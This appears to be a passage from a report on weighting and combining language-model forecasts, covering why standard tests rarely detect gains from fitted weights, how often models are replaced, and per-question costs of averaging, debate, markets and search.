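If optimal weights would reduce the error by a share x, detecting the gain takes about 31/x questions. For the two forecasters with error variances of 1 and 1.1, x is 0.63%, so the test needs about 5,000 questions, although fitted weights should start to beat the simple average after about 160. With between 160 and 5,000 questions, fitted weights can help, but an ordinary test is unlikely to detect the improvement.

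*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result about the standard procedure, in which researchers first fit the forecasting models and then fit the weights. Researchers choose the weights that minimize the error, so a small mistake in them hardly changes the average error. To a first approximation, estimating the weights therefore adds no random variation to the statistic for comparing the two combinations.

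The usual test assumes that this statistic follows a normal distribution, which is wrong when the fitted and equal weights are close. The test then almost never rejects the simple average, whether or not better weights exist. In one simulation, equal weights were slightly worse than the best weights. With 5,000 observations, half for fitting and half for testing, the usual test detected the difference about 1% of the time under squared error and never under log loss. A corrected test detected it 65% of the time under squared error and 69% under log loss.

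Larger differences can also go undetected. When the best weight on one of two models was 25%, the usual test rejected equal weights less than half the time whenever the sample had fewer than 1,000 observations.

Part of the combination puzzle may therefore come from weak tests. When a study finds no significant difference, researchers keep the simple average only because it is their default. But weak tests cannot explain why fitted weights sometimes do much worse, as regression weights did on the American survey of forecasters. Estimation error still explains those results better. And a gain too small to detect in 1,000 questions will rarely matter to someone with only 100 to answer.

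Frazier and colleagues recommend fitting the component models and the weights together where possible. For daily returns on the S&P 500 stock index, joint fitting clearly beat equal weights (p = 0.00006), while fitting the weights separately did not (p = 0.83). Users of commercial language models usually can't fit them jointly because they can't refit the models.

### Weights for models that are soon replaced

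Collecting more questions takes time, and companies keep replacing their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, according to TestingCatalog, and GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, according to CloudZero. With GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in between, that makes at least four replacements in 266 days, or about one every 67 days. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, according to Apidog, and had replaced it with Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2 by November 9, a similar pace of about one replacement every 76 days.

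The 8,556 ForecastBench questions in Peng and colleagues' data came from rounds spread over 686 days, so questions accumulated at about 12 a day. The table gives the estimated number of a model's live forecasts that have known outcomes on the day a user replaces the model, if the model answers every question. A user who skips every other OpenAI release keeps each model for about 133 days.

| Time until a question resolves | Model replaced after 67 days | Model replaced after 76 days | Model replaced after 133 days |
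|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 440 | 550 | 1,240 |
| 90 days | 0 | 0 | 520 |

These are the most each model ever has, and a panel has fewer because it changes whenever any member does. If three companies each replace their model every 67 days at staggered times, and the user always switches to the newest, the same three models stay together for about 22 days, which is too short for even a 30-day question to resolve.

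A new model can also answer old questions that resolved after its training data ended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026, 126 days before the model's release. At ForecastBench's rate, about 1,500 questions would have resolved between the cutoff and the release, and about 2,600 by early December. Either number is more than enough to fit three weights but too small to confirm a gain of 0.005 if s is 0.1. The model must also answer without web search, or with a filter that reliably hides the outcomes.

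Labelled items such as graded essays do not have this problem, because the labels remain valid and a new judge can rate all the old items on the day it comes out.

### The cost of one question

Providers charge by the token, with separate prices for input (the text a model reads) and output (the text it writes). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon costs $4 and $20 from December 1, 2026, according to CostBench's *All Google Gemini API Plans & Pricing*.

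The table compares four ways of using these three models on one question. The token counts and labelling costs are assumptions:

- The question and its background take up 3,000 tokens.
- Each call produces 2,000 tokens, including hidden reasoning, and other models can read 500 of them.
- In the debate round, each model rereads the question and all three answers.
- Each market call adds 500 input tokens for the rules and prices.
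- Fitting uses 500 past questions, and the user spreads the cost over 1,000 new ones.
- An expert label costs $5.

| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 3 | 9,000 | 6,000 | $0.29 |
| Fitted weights, free outcomes | 4.5 | 13,500 | 9,000 | $0.43 |
| Average after one debate round | 6 | 22,500 | 12,000 | $0.61 |
| Three-round market | 9 | 31,500 | 18,000 | $0.89 |
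| Fitted weights, expert labels | 4.5 | 13,500 | 9,000 | $2.93 |

Output accounts for about three quarters of the cost of the model calls, so discounts for reusing a stored prompt save little. Labelling is by far the largest expense, but its cost is fixed. If it were spread over 10,000 new questions instead of 1,000, fitted weights with expert labels would cost $0.55 per question, slightly less than the debate.

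### More evidence or a better model for the same money

Google charges $14 per 1,000 searches after a monthly free allowance, or 1.4 cents each. If each search also adds 2,000 tokens to every model's prompt, its total cost is about 6 cents. The debate round adds $0.32 per question, which would pay for five searches. The market adds $0.61, which would pay for ten. The extra cost of fitted weights would pay for two searches if outcomes are free, or about 45 with expert labels.

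For a system that does not yet search, the searches are probably the better use of the money. In the AIA Forecaster, adding search improved the score six times as much as adding the supervisor did. But that compares some search with none, and a system that already searches well would gain less from five more searches. The same $0.32 would also let each model reason for 4,900 tokens instead of 2,000. More reasoning helped in all eight of Metaculus's comparisons.

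Users of a cheaper model can switch to a stronger one instead of adding debate. GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra, but one round of debate among three copies of Sol costs about $0.17, more than the $0.13 for a single answer from Astra. Peng and colleagues looked for pairs of models whose combined input price was below that of the best model in their group. With fitted linear weights, such a pair matched the best model in only 2 of 16 groups, compared with 11 when pairs of any price were allowed. Some of the best models, such as GPT-5 Mini, were cheap, which left few cheaper pairs to try.

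Model prices also fall while a user collects the data needed to set weights. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1, and OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol as offering "near-Astra performance at a lower cost".

Testing the debate on 3,140 questions would cost about $1,900. That covers the simple average too, because the debate starts from the same independent answers. With five linked questions per event, as in the earlier example, the cost would rise to about $5,700. Adding a debate round costs $0.32 per question, so $1,900 would pay for about 6,000 questions. A user with fewer questions would spend more on testing the debate than on using it.
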